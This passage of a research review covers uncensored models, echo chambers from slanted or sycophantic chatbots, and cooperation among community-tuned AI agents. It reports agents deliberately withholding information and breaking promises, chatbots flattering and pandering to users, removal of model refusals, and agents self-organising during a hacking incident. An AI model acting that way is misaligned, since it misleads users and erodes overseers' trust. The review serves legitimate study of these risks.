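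Published software gives a better idea of what people build. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of distasteful but legal material.

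Lin and colleagues found only 229 such applications and considered 14 of them (about 6%) malicious. All 14 offered role-play or stories with adult or offensive content. Two security professionals read through each project and concluded that most had benign purposes. The two shares come from different periods and searches, so they don't show that users became more malicious. They suggest that the 25% depends heavily on who classifies the applications and how.

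The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, before the automated software appeared. 10a Labs attributes the rise to sites that made the models easier to install. Most of the applications probably have few users, since together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of roughly seven each.

Neither study traces a crime or an injury to a particular model, so the counts measure only availability. There are signs of criminal interest, though. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, most of them advertising applications for purposes such as writing malicious code. They also describe a commercial role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, which had begun to remove prompts involving child sexual abuse while some of its users looked for ways around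 the rules. That is serious, but 32 listings and one service can't show how much harm uncensored models add beyond what people could already do without them.

The studies also provide little evidence about communities such as congregations, professions or language groups. Nearly all the makers in 10a Labs' data appear only as account names, and the company did not try to identify them. Some accounts belong to groups, such as a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers, but its members have a type of hardware in common. Lin and colleagues found one application with an obvious ideology, a chatbot that imitates Adolf Hitler, and do not suggest that an organised movement made it. On this evidence, uncensored models come mainly from hobbyists and a few companies, who are separate from the communities that want a model to share their values. A community could still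 start from an uncensored model, knowingly or not, and end up with a model that lacks the same limits.

### Why people want models that don't refuse

Nobody seems to have surveyed users about what they do with these models. The closest evidence is makers' descriptions of their models, which Lin and colleagues sorted by keyword. Makers advertise about 44% of the models for uncensored content in general, 30% for adult role-play (with dark or self-harm themes as well as erotic ones), 20% for adult storytelling, 7% for unrestricted coding, nearly 4% for offensive cybersecurity and just over 3% for medical advice or anatomy. Many models are advertised for several uses. Makers have reasons to describe their work attractively, so these figures reflect what they think will appeal to users.

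Lin and colleagues call all of these "malicious functionalities", but the label fits some much better than others. An adult who wants an explicit story about other adults may break a platform's rules without harming anyone. Crime and war novelists need villains who say terrible things. These users' disagreements with a model's developer are often about taste, on which communities might reasonably differ.

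Professional users mostly want to avoid over-refusal, a model's habit of refusing legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models for coding, medicine or cybersecurity, and explain that models are more likely to refuse questions in these fields because they touch on sensitive knowledge. The problem is worst in security. Companies test their own defences by attacking them, and the code they ask for may be identical to what a criminal hacker would want. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports on a start-up that makes money by removing refusals, which helps security teams but also creates new opportunities for misuse.

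These are good reasons for a model to refuse less in a particular setting. They are weaker reasons for removing refusals on every subject, since a novelist who wants darker scenes has no need for working malware. Tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of removing refusals suit these motives badly. Sexual content is a much more common selling point than hacking, yet the uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware and only 40% of requests for adult content. The figures are rough because there were only five requests on each subject, but a writer who downloaded one of these models for its fiction could easily have got one more willing to help with malware than to write sexual scenes.

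## Do community-tuned models create echo chambers?

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear opinions they already hold, rarely hear them challenged, and become surer of them as a result. Online forums had this reputation long before people trained models on them, and Kumar and colleagues raised the same worry about their own subreddit-tuned models. The worry is that a model repeats its group's slant, that talking to it makes members more extreme or more certain, and that this process reinforces itself. Researchers have shown that tuned models can repeat a slant. The evidence about users comes from studies of slanted and flattering chatbots in general, and researchers have shown the full loop only in simulations.

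### Models that repeat a group's slant

Wald and Pfahler (2023) ran an early test in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, on each of six collections of online discussion. Four came from Reddit and covered stock trading, cryptocurrency, Covid-19 in general, and opposition to pandemic rules. The other two came from a Christian forum (ChristianChat) and a Muslim forum (Ummah). Each model trained on between 1.5 and 2.8 million posts paired with replies.

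Wald and Pfahler then gave every model 266 prompts about groups of people, such as "What do you think about women?", and collected 50 replies to each. Software scored the tone of the replies from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

| Model | Prompts about Christians | About Jews | About Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before tuning | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 |
| Tuned on ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 |
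| Tuned on Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Tuned on WallStreetBets (stock trading) | −0.059 | 0.078 | −0.066 |

Tuning a model on a community's writing can reduce a prejudice as well as add one. The base model already wrote more warmly about Christians than about Muslims. Tuning on the Christian forum nearly doubled that gap, while tuning on the Muslim forum almost closed it. The cryptocurrency model was also more even-handed about rich and poor people than its base model.

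The scores are crude because the software rates "poor" as negative and "gay" as toxic, and replies often repeat the prompt's words. GPT-Neo also had no safety training, so a modern assistant might not pick up a forum's prejudices as readily.

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each of six groups of Twitter users who discussed dieting and body image. One group promoted eating disorders and another opposed them. The researchers mixed in the Alpaca instructions so that the models could still follow requests. In 248 of 300 comparisons, a specialist judged the tuned model's tweet more typical of the group than one from an untuned model that had 250 of the group's tweets in its prompt.

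The researchers also had the models answer a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. On body-image concern, the model tuned on the group that promoted eating disorders scored 45.0, the keto-diet model 33.3 and the model tuned on the opposing group 13.3. The questionnaire is designed for people, so a model's score can't diagnose anyone, but the models had learned beliefs as well as vocabulary. Chu and colleagues intended the models for finding communities at risk. If members of the group that promoted eating disorders used its model as an assistant, it would repeat the ideas that endanger them.

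Newer work shows that a slant can spread beyond the subjects a group trains on. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tuned pairs of identical models on the preferences of simulated users. One copy's users were 90% Democrats, and the other copy's were 90% Republicans. The simulated users ranked answers by each answer's popularity with their party in real surveys. The researchers then tested both copies on 160 survey questions that sharply divide the parties and that neither copy had trained on. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

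When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole subject from the training data, such as foreign policy, the Qwen copies still disagreed on about as many of that subject's questions as before. Mistral's slant carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. Gentler training reduced disagreement to only 3% of questions for Qwen and 4% for Mistral. The researchers chose the 90:10 split and the strong training to make any effect visible, so the larger figures don't predict how far a real community's model would move.

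Tuning can also change whom a model agrees with. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb et al., 2026) found in nearly 150,000 controlled conversations that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Fine-tuning on different political texts could largely erase this difference or reverse it. A conservative group might reasonably want to erase it, but a model with the reverse bias would be less receptive to the group's critics than to its members.

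### What slanted and flattering chatbots do to people

Experiments on how AI models affect people's opinions have used ordinary models that researchers instructed to lean one way or to flatter, or trained to persuade. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned a community's members to use a model tuned on the community's own posts and measured the effect on their opinions.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. After a short conversation with the conservative model, Democrats cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model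 raised education spending by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

Those shifts moved people towards the other party, whereas an echo chamber would reinforce the views they already held. Results for people who already shared the model's leaning were mixed. The other task used obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Compared with the neutral model, a like-minded one made people more opposed to policies associated with the other party, but not measurably more supportive of policies associated with their own. Fisher and colleagues suspect that many participants already supported their own side's policies too strongly to move much further.

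A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured deliberate persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on an earlier version of the model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with stronger human opponents, including four world champions of competitive debating.

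Small models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which a community could run itself, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to GPT-4o's in August 2024. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no measurable effect. So a community might not make a model more persuasive by training it on the community's best arguments, but probably could by optimising it to change minds. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

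Flattery is a more likely problem than persuasion, because most communities have little need to persuade members of what they already believe. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and validate them too readily, across 11 ordinary models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

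These quarrels were personal, but flattery has a similar effect in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes their designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 people talked about gun control with GPT-4o, which had no special instructions, validated their views or questioned them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Chatbots that validated people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that questioned those views made them less so.

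The last experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A community's model can therefore be polite, accurate in every sentence and free of flattery, and still push its users further toward one side by omitting facts that support the other. A model that answers from a congregation's own library could do this without any change to its weights.

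### Chatbots can also correct false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can work against an echo chamber. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a popular belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Supporters of both parties changed their minds after three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% of people gave it up entirely.

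Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than among participants who had not read this, and they argued more. If people come to see every model as belonging to one side, models may become less able to correct the mistakes of people on the other side.

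A chatbot's slant seems to matter less than its accuracy. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from GPT-5.1. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles and could search only that side's news outlets, plus fact-checking sites such as Snopes. In the first of two experiments, 412 people rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, then checked the headlines with both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by 0.93 on average, and when it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78. These effects largely held whichever side the chatbot and the user were on, except that a politically distant chatbot was less convincing about true headlines that favoured the other side.

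But people also believed the chatbots' mistakes. When one wrongly labelled a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96. The two chatbots were correct about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of headline, partly because both consulted outside fact-checkers. A community that tuned a model only on its own archive would have no such check. He and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 one in which chatbots were just as good at increasing it.

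### Do people choose a chatbot from their own side?

In the second experiment by He and colleagues, 293 people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot after seeing examples of each one's news sources. Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, even though its listed sources included The Guardian and MSNBC.

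Real products attract different audiences too, though the differences are smaller. Törnberg and colleagues draw on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems, then picked one to help them answer questions and were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one with payment. Most people (71%) went back to a model they had chosen before, which could be due to habit or perceived quality as well as politics.

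*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* describes three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. When people wrote their own prompts, they showed little sign of seeking support for their views. But when they had to choose among arguments that ChatGPT offered, they more often chose ones that agreed with their views.

Elon Musk's Grok is the best-known chatbot with a deliberate political slant. He and colleagues describe it as configured to be "not woke" and to give conservative answers. But its influence may be milder than its reputation suggests. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* reports that the Financial Times compared chatbots' answers with survey responses from tens of thousands of people. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, which for conservative hardliners meant towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged people towards the centre-left.

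Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, has its own chatbot, Arya. The Washington Post tested it alongside the larger companies' models, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Arya is closer than Grok to a chatbot for a particular community, although Gab, not its users, controls it.

Such products have a limited audience. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 8% said they used Grok. Most users therefore share a few general chatbots, but they may not hear the same things from them. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which simulated users with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines.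 The users never stated their ideology, yet the chatbots moved towards their initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to each side. This seems to conflict with the Financial Times' result. A chatbot might give moderate answers to a survey and still drift towards its user's views over a long conversation, but the simulated users may also have been more insistent than real ones. A shared model could therefore produce a separate echo chamber for each user, which would be harder to notice than an openly partisan chatbot.

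### When the output becomes the training data

Suppose 60% of a forum's members favour one answer to a question and 40% favour another. A model trained on their posts exaggerates the majority by squaring each share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Squaring the majority's 60% share and the minority's 40% gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. If the forum retrains the model on its own output and the shares shift the same way each time, the majority's share rises to 84%, then 96%. After three rounds the minority view is down to 4%, though no member has changed their mind.

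Fresh human text slows this down. If half of the training data in each later round comes from members who still split 60:40, the majority's share rises from 69% to 77%, then 82%, and levels off at 90%. But the fresh text will also drift if members start to repeat the model or dissenters leave. Text from another group's model could also bring that model's traits into the archive.

This is an illustration, not a measurement of any real model. The squaring is an assumption, though preference tuning that always rewards the most common answer could well exaggerate the size of a majority.

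Törnberg and colleagues simulated a different feedback loop, in which people sort themselves among models. The simulation had 5,000 users with varied politics and four models that started out nearly alike. Users tended to choose the model closest to their own views, and each model moved towards the average view of its current users. Another rule pulled every model back towards a common starting point. Small initial differences grew as each model attracted a more distinct audience and learned from it. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the divergence largely disappeared.

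The models drifted apart only if users cared enough about politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The choices people made in the companion experiment are consistent with the models either drifting apart or staying together, depending on how clearly users can see political differences between them. Nobody has yet tested whether people would prefer one of the researchers' tuned copies to the other, which is one step in the loop.

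A community-tuned model already has a politically or culturally distinct audience, so the sorting stage is unnecessary. The danger is repeated training on the judgments of the users who stay. In a small test, Törnberg and colleagues kept the questions and the 90:10 split fixed and increased the number of simulated users rating each answer from 10 to 50. The share of unseen questions on which the two copies disagreed rose from 21% to 33%. More feedback from the same kind of users moved the models further apart, but the researchers ran each condition only once, on a very small model.

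The loop can also involve just one person. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who talks to a flattering chatbot. The user shares a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. Even this user could spiral into a false belief. The model shows that good reasoning isn't a complete defence, but it doesn't show how often real users come to believe false things this way.

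### Rewarding answers that both sides rate well

People tend to avoid chatbots that challenge them, although such chatbots are the most obvious remedy for echo chambers. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred the validating chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. A community that chose its model by members' ratings would probably reject one that challenged them.

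Bridging methods instead reward an answer for winning approval from people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does with the corrections that users attach to posts on X. In its basic form, the Community Notes system predicts how user u will rate note n as follows:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ measures how generous the user is. The product fᵤfₙ measures how well the note's viewpoint matches the user's. The software infers these viewpoints from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval that shared viewpoint can't explain, and a note needs a high iₙ to appear under a post.

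A note that pleases only the larger side therefore scores poorly, much as a principle fails under CIP's rule if one cluster of members rejects it. Reinforcement learning from community feedback, the method behind Tang's proposal for community-scale assistants, would train a model using this kind of score as the reward. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses a related standard to judge whether AI responses are neutral.

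A simpler option is to pool feedback from different groups before training. When Törnberg and colleagues replaced half of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which the copies disagreed fell from 32% to 17%. With full pooling, it fell to 4%. Unlike bridging, however, pooling lets a majority outvote a minority.

Both remedies can also conflict with the purpose of a community-tuned model. If a Catholic diocese trained its model only on answers about assisted dying that humanists also rated highly, the model would stop explaining what the diocese believes. Bridging works better for factual claims and for descriptions of people outside the group, since a diocese can keep its doctrine and still want humanists to recognise their own position in the model's account of it. Bridging also needs raters who disagree, so a forum whose members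 all think alike would have to invite outsiders to rate its model's answers.

Even where a bridging system exists, people may stop using it. Early research cited by He and colleagues links the arrival of the Grok and Perplexity chatbots on X with lower use of Community Notes. A chatbot answers in seconds, while a note appears only after enough people from different sides have rated it.

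## Can agents tuned by different communities work together?

Communities can run their tuned models as agents, which act through tools or messages over several steps. These agents may have to deal with other communities' agents, for instance to share a building or agree on a joint statement. Common formats already let agents exchange messages, but they don't determine what should happen when their communities disagree. Nobody seems to have published a test of agents tuned by different communities. The closest experiments mostly found that agents cooperated badly for reasons other than a clash of values.

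### Formats, meanings and rules

Suppose a hospice has volunteers from the Catholic diocese and the humanist association, and the two groups' agents have to write a leaflet for patients together. The agents need a shared message format, so that each can read what the other sends. They need shared meanings, so that "a dignified death" covers the same things for both. They also need shared rules for settling conflicts, so that when they can't agree on a sentence, they can still choose one and stick to it.

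Message formats for agents are already well developed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent using A2A publishes an "agent card" listing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and gets back the result, without a programmer having to write special code for that pair. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let an agent check who issued a card.

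The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) now belong to the same foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that MCP's main software kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. The protocol's new version puts the sender's identity and abilities in every request, so any copy of a server can answer without storing earlier messages. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and the big cloud companies have built it into their services. However, Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it.

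Even a company whose agents all serve the same business can find gaps in the protocol that connects them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at Eon, a cloud data company, says A2A didn't carry the identity of the person who had asked a question, or enough about an answer's sources for somebody else to check it. Eon would still choose A2A.

Shared meanings are harder. The diocese's agent might take "a dignified death" to mean good care until a natural death, while the humanists' agent might include assisted dying. A2A would deliver the phrase correctly, but the agents might not notice that they understood it differently. Businesses have a milder form of this problem. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), the head of the data company Collibra warns that firms can't trust agents' answers if their own people don't agree on what business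 terms mean. A firm can fix that with a glossary. The diocese and the humanists may never agree on what dignity means, but their agents could avoid the word and state whether the leaflet covers assisted dying.

That would leave their disagreement unresolved, and neither protocol has a rule for settling it. A security chief quoted by CBINEWS compares the protocols to a dial tone, which connects a call but doesn't determine who may make it. A2A also doesn't cover what an agent does inside its own process, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes. A card can therefore advertise that an agent writes leaflets, but the standard doesn't enforce any promise about what the leaflets contain.

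### Two agents with different conventions

A small game shows why agents that can talk to each other may still fail to work together. When wording is disputed, the diocese's convention is to refer it to a chaplain, while the humanists' is to hold a vote. Each agent prefers its own group's convention, but would rather follow the other's than have no leaflet. The table gives the diocese's payoff first.

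| | Humanists' agent accepts the chaplain | Humanists' agent insists on a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Diocese's agent insists on the chaplain | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Diocese's agent accepts a vote | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both insist, both get 0. Suppose instead that each agent chooses at random, and the diocese's agent insists with probability p. The humanists' agent then gets p on average by giving way and 2(1 − p) by insisting. It has no reason to prefer either when the two are equal, which happens at p = 2/3. The game is symmetrical, so the same goes for the other side. This is the game's mixed equilibrium, in which neither agent can do better by changing its odds. The agents end up with the chaplain 2/9 of the time, with a vote 2/9 of the time and with no leaflet 5/9 of the time. Each gets

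(2/9 × 2) + (2/9 × 1) = 2/3

which is less than the 1 it would get by always giving way to a partner that always insisted.

Taking turns gives each agent a payoff of 2 on its own turn and 1 on the other's, or 1.5 on average. Once both know whose turn it is, neither gains by breaking the arrangement, since an agent that insists out of turn gets 0 instead of 1. So they need a common rule about who goes first, but no outside enforcement. A message format doesn't supply that rule, because agents can use it to propose taking turns or to reply that the other side should always give way. Polycentric governance would have the same problem whenever two authorities disagreed.

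A community might also be tempted to tune its agent never to give way. Suppose agents meet at random, and flexible ones take turns with each other but yield to stubborn ones. A stubborn agent gets 2 from a flexible partner and 0 from a stubborn one, while a flexible agent gets 1.5 and 1. If s is the share of agents that are stubborn, stubbornness pays as long as

2(1 − s) > 1.5(1 − s) + s

which is true until s reaches one third. By then every agent averages 1.33 instead of 1.5, so each group has gained nothing by its tuning and all are worse off.

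The game also assumes that any leaflet is better than none. If the diocese would rather have no leaflet than one that presents assisted dying as an ordinary option, its payoff from giving way can be below zero, and it has no reason to take turns. For some moral disagreements, the best available outcome may be for each side to produce its own leaflet.

### Agents that split along labels

Agents can form camps even when they have nothing to disagree about. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put together groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents running on models from three, four or five open-weight families, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others of its choice.

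The groups played two games. In Leader Election, they had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they had to vote out members until they reached a set size, and each removal required about two thirds of the votes. Agents had no personal goals, assigned characters or rewards for siding with their own family.

The researchers varied only the labels that agents saw. Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true model family, and some saw family names that the researchers had shuffled so that every agent had a false one. They ran each setup 50 times. To find factions, they counted how often an agent's next vote matched the vote that another agent had just sent it, then had software sort the agents into clusters on that basis. The score in the table is about 0 if the clusters have nothing to do with the labels and 1 if they match exactly. (For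 groups without labels, it compares the clusters with the true families.)

| Labels that agents saw | Faction score, Leader Election | Faction score, Exclusion | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 96% |
| True family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 81% |
| Shuffled family | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 86% |

Agents split into factions in all 24 setups that labelled them by model family, and in none of the 12 without labels. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels, the factions mostly followed the false labels rather than the models' real families. The agents also split when colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names, so the families' reputations don't explain the factions. The agents seem to have believed the labels, since 78% of answers repeated the false label when the researchers asked mislabelled models which family they belonged to.

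Groups with true labels took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more tokens. Success fell only from 100% to 96% in Leader Election with nine agents, but from 82.5% to 50% in Exclusion with 12. The success averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was almost impossible, since only eight of 100 groups without labels succeeded and none with labels did. If that game is included, average success falls from 81% to 67%.

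Exclusion is a lot like a television elimination contest, so the models may partly have been imitating the alliances contestants form. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, since factions also appeared when the agents elected a leader to answer difficult science questions. Groups of nine got 82% of these questions right without labels and 75% with them.

The experiment gave agents different labels but the same objective, and nobody tuned them to hold particular beliefs. It suggests that two agents with identical values might cooperate less when one is labeled "diocese" and the other "humanist". It can't show that differences in belief would keep a diocese's agent and a humanist's agent from cooperating.

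Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding identities from the agents and leaving them visible only to the software that coordinates the group. This is easy inside one company, but it fits badly with A2A, whose signed cards let agents check whom they are dealing with. People may also need to trace which model an agent runs on when something goes wrong. A community's name can also help an agent interpret a message. The humanists' agent would interpret "a dignified death" better if it knew that a diocese had sent the message.

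### Changing the values of some agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) did vary values, in a simulated community of 25 agents that all ran on GPT-4o. The agents had to earn a living from three factories, and any that couldn't cover their daily needs died. Each day, an agent could choose a workplace, look for a better one, send messages, give resources away or attack another agent.

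A factory's output depended on its number of workers, n. It produced this share of its maximum:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

Six workers produced half of a factory's maximum output and 12 produced 86%, so agents gained by working together, up to a point. The three factories' maximums added up to 25 units a day, and each agent consumed about one. Since a factory never quite reached its maximum, the original factories couldn't support 25 agents indefinitely.

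The researchers used written instructions to strengthen or weaken one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values at a time. They measured the outcome as the average population over the simulation divided by the starting population. When every agent had the same instruction, weakening benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening power or stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement) kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference.

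Zhang and colleagues also estimated a safety margin, the gap between the size at which the community was stable and the size below which it tended to die out. The margin was normally 19.0 agents. It fell to 5.4 when they weakened the agents' concern for benevolence and to 11.2 when they weakened concern for power, but rose to 21.4 when they weakened concern for tradition. Too little concern for power therefore made the community more fragile, although too much also harmed it. Strengthening tradition made agents more cooperative and their wealth more equal, but slightly reduced the population.

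In the results most relevant to mixed communities, only some of the agents received the instruction. Outcomes changed abruptly once about 25% of agents (six of the 25) had weakened benevolence, but only at about 75% for strengthened power. A community of agents may therefore cope with many ambitious members but only a few callous ones.

The exact thresholds are of little use outside this simulation. They changed when the researchers used a different model, and the simulated world was deliberately harsh, with no laws or institutions. Instructions also give an agent weaker and less lasting values than training might.

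The mixed communities also combined agents that had a special instruction with ordinary GPT-4o agents, which is different from mixing the agents of a diocese and a humanist association. Weakened benevolence is more like the loss of a shared limit than a difference of opinion, since nearly every community wants its neighbours' agents not to rob it. The study gives some reason to worry about variants that have lost such limits, even if they are a minority, but it provides much less evidence about two groups whose values are both decent but different.

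### Bad teamwork without any conflict

The diocese's agent and the humanists' agent might fail to produce a leaflet for reasons unrelated to their values. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed groups of ten copies of the same model to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each copy held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish its tasks. Sharing carried no penalty, so each copy's best strategy was to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for and hand in finished work.

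A program that followed this strategy completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks well enough. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, the result was 15%.

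Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models withheld information on purpose, and the models' written reasoning included explicit decisions to do so. The test in which software made the requests may exaggerate this. o3-mini achieved only 17% of the best score in that test, but it answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary game. A model that refuses to share would do badly in both, so the flood of automatic requests may have changed how o3-mini behaved. Whatever the cause, a small bonus for sharing improved the performance of the models that withheld information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of those that were bad at the task.

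Programming agents have similar trouble. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The agents often sent vague, late or wrong messages, and they made mistaken assumptions about each other's plans. They also broke explicit promises, which is a bad sign for any agreement between communities. Letting agents send messages reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate.

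These experiments used models from 2025, and newer agents can sometimes organise themselves far better. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident. About 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents had organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and tasks that nobody had designed. Better teamwork would help communities' agents reach agreements, but this case shows that it doesn't make agents respect limits.

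### One model that consults the others

In the design called Modular Pluralism, separate community models work together through a main model, so they don't have to interact directly. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built it by training six adapters for Mistral-7B on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. For each question, the six small models wrote comments, and a larger model such as ChatGPT used them to write its answer.

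The comments helped more than an instruction to be even-handed. Human judges compared the system's answers with those of ChatGPT instructed to reflect diverse values, and thought the system's answer covered more perspectives in 63% of cases and ChatGPT's in 17%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was smaller, at 46% to 29.5%. The comments also raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 60% to 73% in classifying whether a given value would support an action, oppose it, or could do either. They helped less in predicting the answers of particular groups of Americans, where accuracy rose from 53% to 56%.

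To match a whole population, the large model works out the probability of each answer once for each community's comment, then takes a weighted average:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here dᵢ is the set of probabilities the model gives after reading community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 10% after reading the diocese's comment and 90% after reading the humanists', and the diocese makes up 60% of the population and the humanists 40%. The combined probability is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 42%. The hospice still has to decide what to print, because this figure describes the disagreement without resolving it.

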